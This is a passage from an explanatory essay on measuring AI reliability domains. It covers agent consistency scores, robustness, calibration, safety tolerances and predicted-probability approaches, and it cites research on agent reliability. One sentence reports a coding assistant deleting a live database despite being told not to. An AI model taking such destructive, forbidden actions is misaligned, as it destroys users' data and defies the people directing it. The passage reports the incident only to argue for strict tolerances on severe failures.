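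Even an exact horizon would describe a domain poorly, because tasks of the same length can be hard for different reasons. A long list of simple additions and one difficult proof might each take a person ten minutes. The list is hard mainly because errors accumulate. If a model gets each addition right 95% of the time, it gets ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. It may fail at the proof because it lacks an idea, in which case splitting the work into smaller steps wouldn't help. Human time corresponds roughly to just one of the 18 demand scales. A horizon measured on software tasks also doesn't support a claim about equally long tasks involving contracts or medical advice.

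### When the same task gets different results

An agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions, such as editing files or making purchases. Suppose agent A succeeds every time at 80% of its tasks and fails every time at the rest, while agent B succeeds in 80% of its attempts at every task. Their average success rate is the same. Testers can look for what A's successful tasks have in common and may find a domain without errors. However testers divide the tasks, B has no reliability domain if the tolerated error rate is below 20%.

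Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by repeating each task and averaging

(2p − 1)²

over the tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A scores 1 and B scores 0.36. Too few attempts make B look better than it is. With five attempts per task, its expected score is 0.49, because chance makes its results on some tasks look more consistent.

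This is one of 12 measures, which the researchers sort into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, changes in data format or rephrased instructions, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures |
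| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, such as protecting personal data, and how serious the violations are |

The researchers applied these measures to 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, and models from the main AI companies had similar scores. The researchers conclude that consistency and predictability most need research.

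As with repeatability and robustness in a classifier, a high score on these measures doesn't establish a reliability domain, since an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. The scores are also less independent of accuracy than the researchers intend. The overall score measures predictability as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent with 95% accuracy that always states 95% confidence gets 0.95, while one with 50% accuracy that always states 50% gets 0.75, although both are perfectly calibrated.

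Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare disasters. They mention that a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite being told not to. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would meet a 3% tolerance. People who deploy agents therefore need a separate, much lower tolerance for severe failures.

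Inconsistency matters outside agent benchmarks too. *Beyond accuracy* ran 12 language models three times each as tools for automating medical assessment. Most were highly accurate when they completed the task, but several that were flawless in one run failed outright in another. A single run could have placed those models among the best.

### Can a predicted probability replace a list of conditions?

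If nobody can list the conditions in which a general-purpose model works, users could instead estimate the probability that it will succeed at each task. They would accept tasks whose predicted probability of error is within their tolerance, and those tasks would form the domain. Unlike a confidence threshold, a prediction from demand ratings doesn't require running the model first, so users could send a task to a more suitable model or to a person before an agent starts work. Zhou and colleagues suggest such uses for their predictor.

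This answers part of the objection by Mock and colleagues. They are right that no finite set of tests can show that a model works for everything, but a user with one task doesn't need that proof. The results on new tasks show that predictions can carry over to questions outside the training data. The results on new benchmarks were weaker, so the predictor needs testing in any new setting before anyone relies on it there. The predictor also needs past tasks with a clear right answer, so for summaries or advice, someone must first decide what counts as success.

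Like other scores, a probability is less useful to buyers and regulators, who have to judge the system before the tasks arrive. If a probability defines the domain, the supplier can also change the domain by changing the predictor. Buyers and regulators therefore need a description of the application, the share of typical tasks the system accepts, and its error rate on the tasks it accepts.

The internet company could combine the two approaches by listing the faults the chatbot should handle and passing on any message whose predicted success is below, say, 98%. It would then randomly sample new messages that the chatbot accepts and check one answer to each. If the first 99 answers are all correct, the company can claim an error rate of at most 3% with 95% confidence, even if the predictor's probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. The claim applies to the average accepted message from its current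 customers, with that version of the model and that threshold. It still holds if the chatbot accepts only one message in ten, but the company will then need nearly as many phone staff as before.
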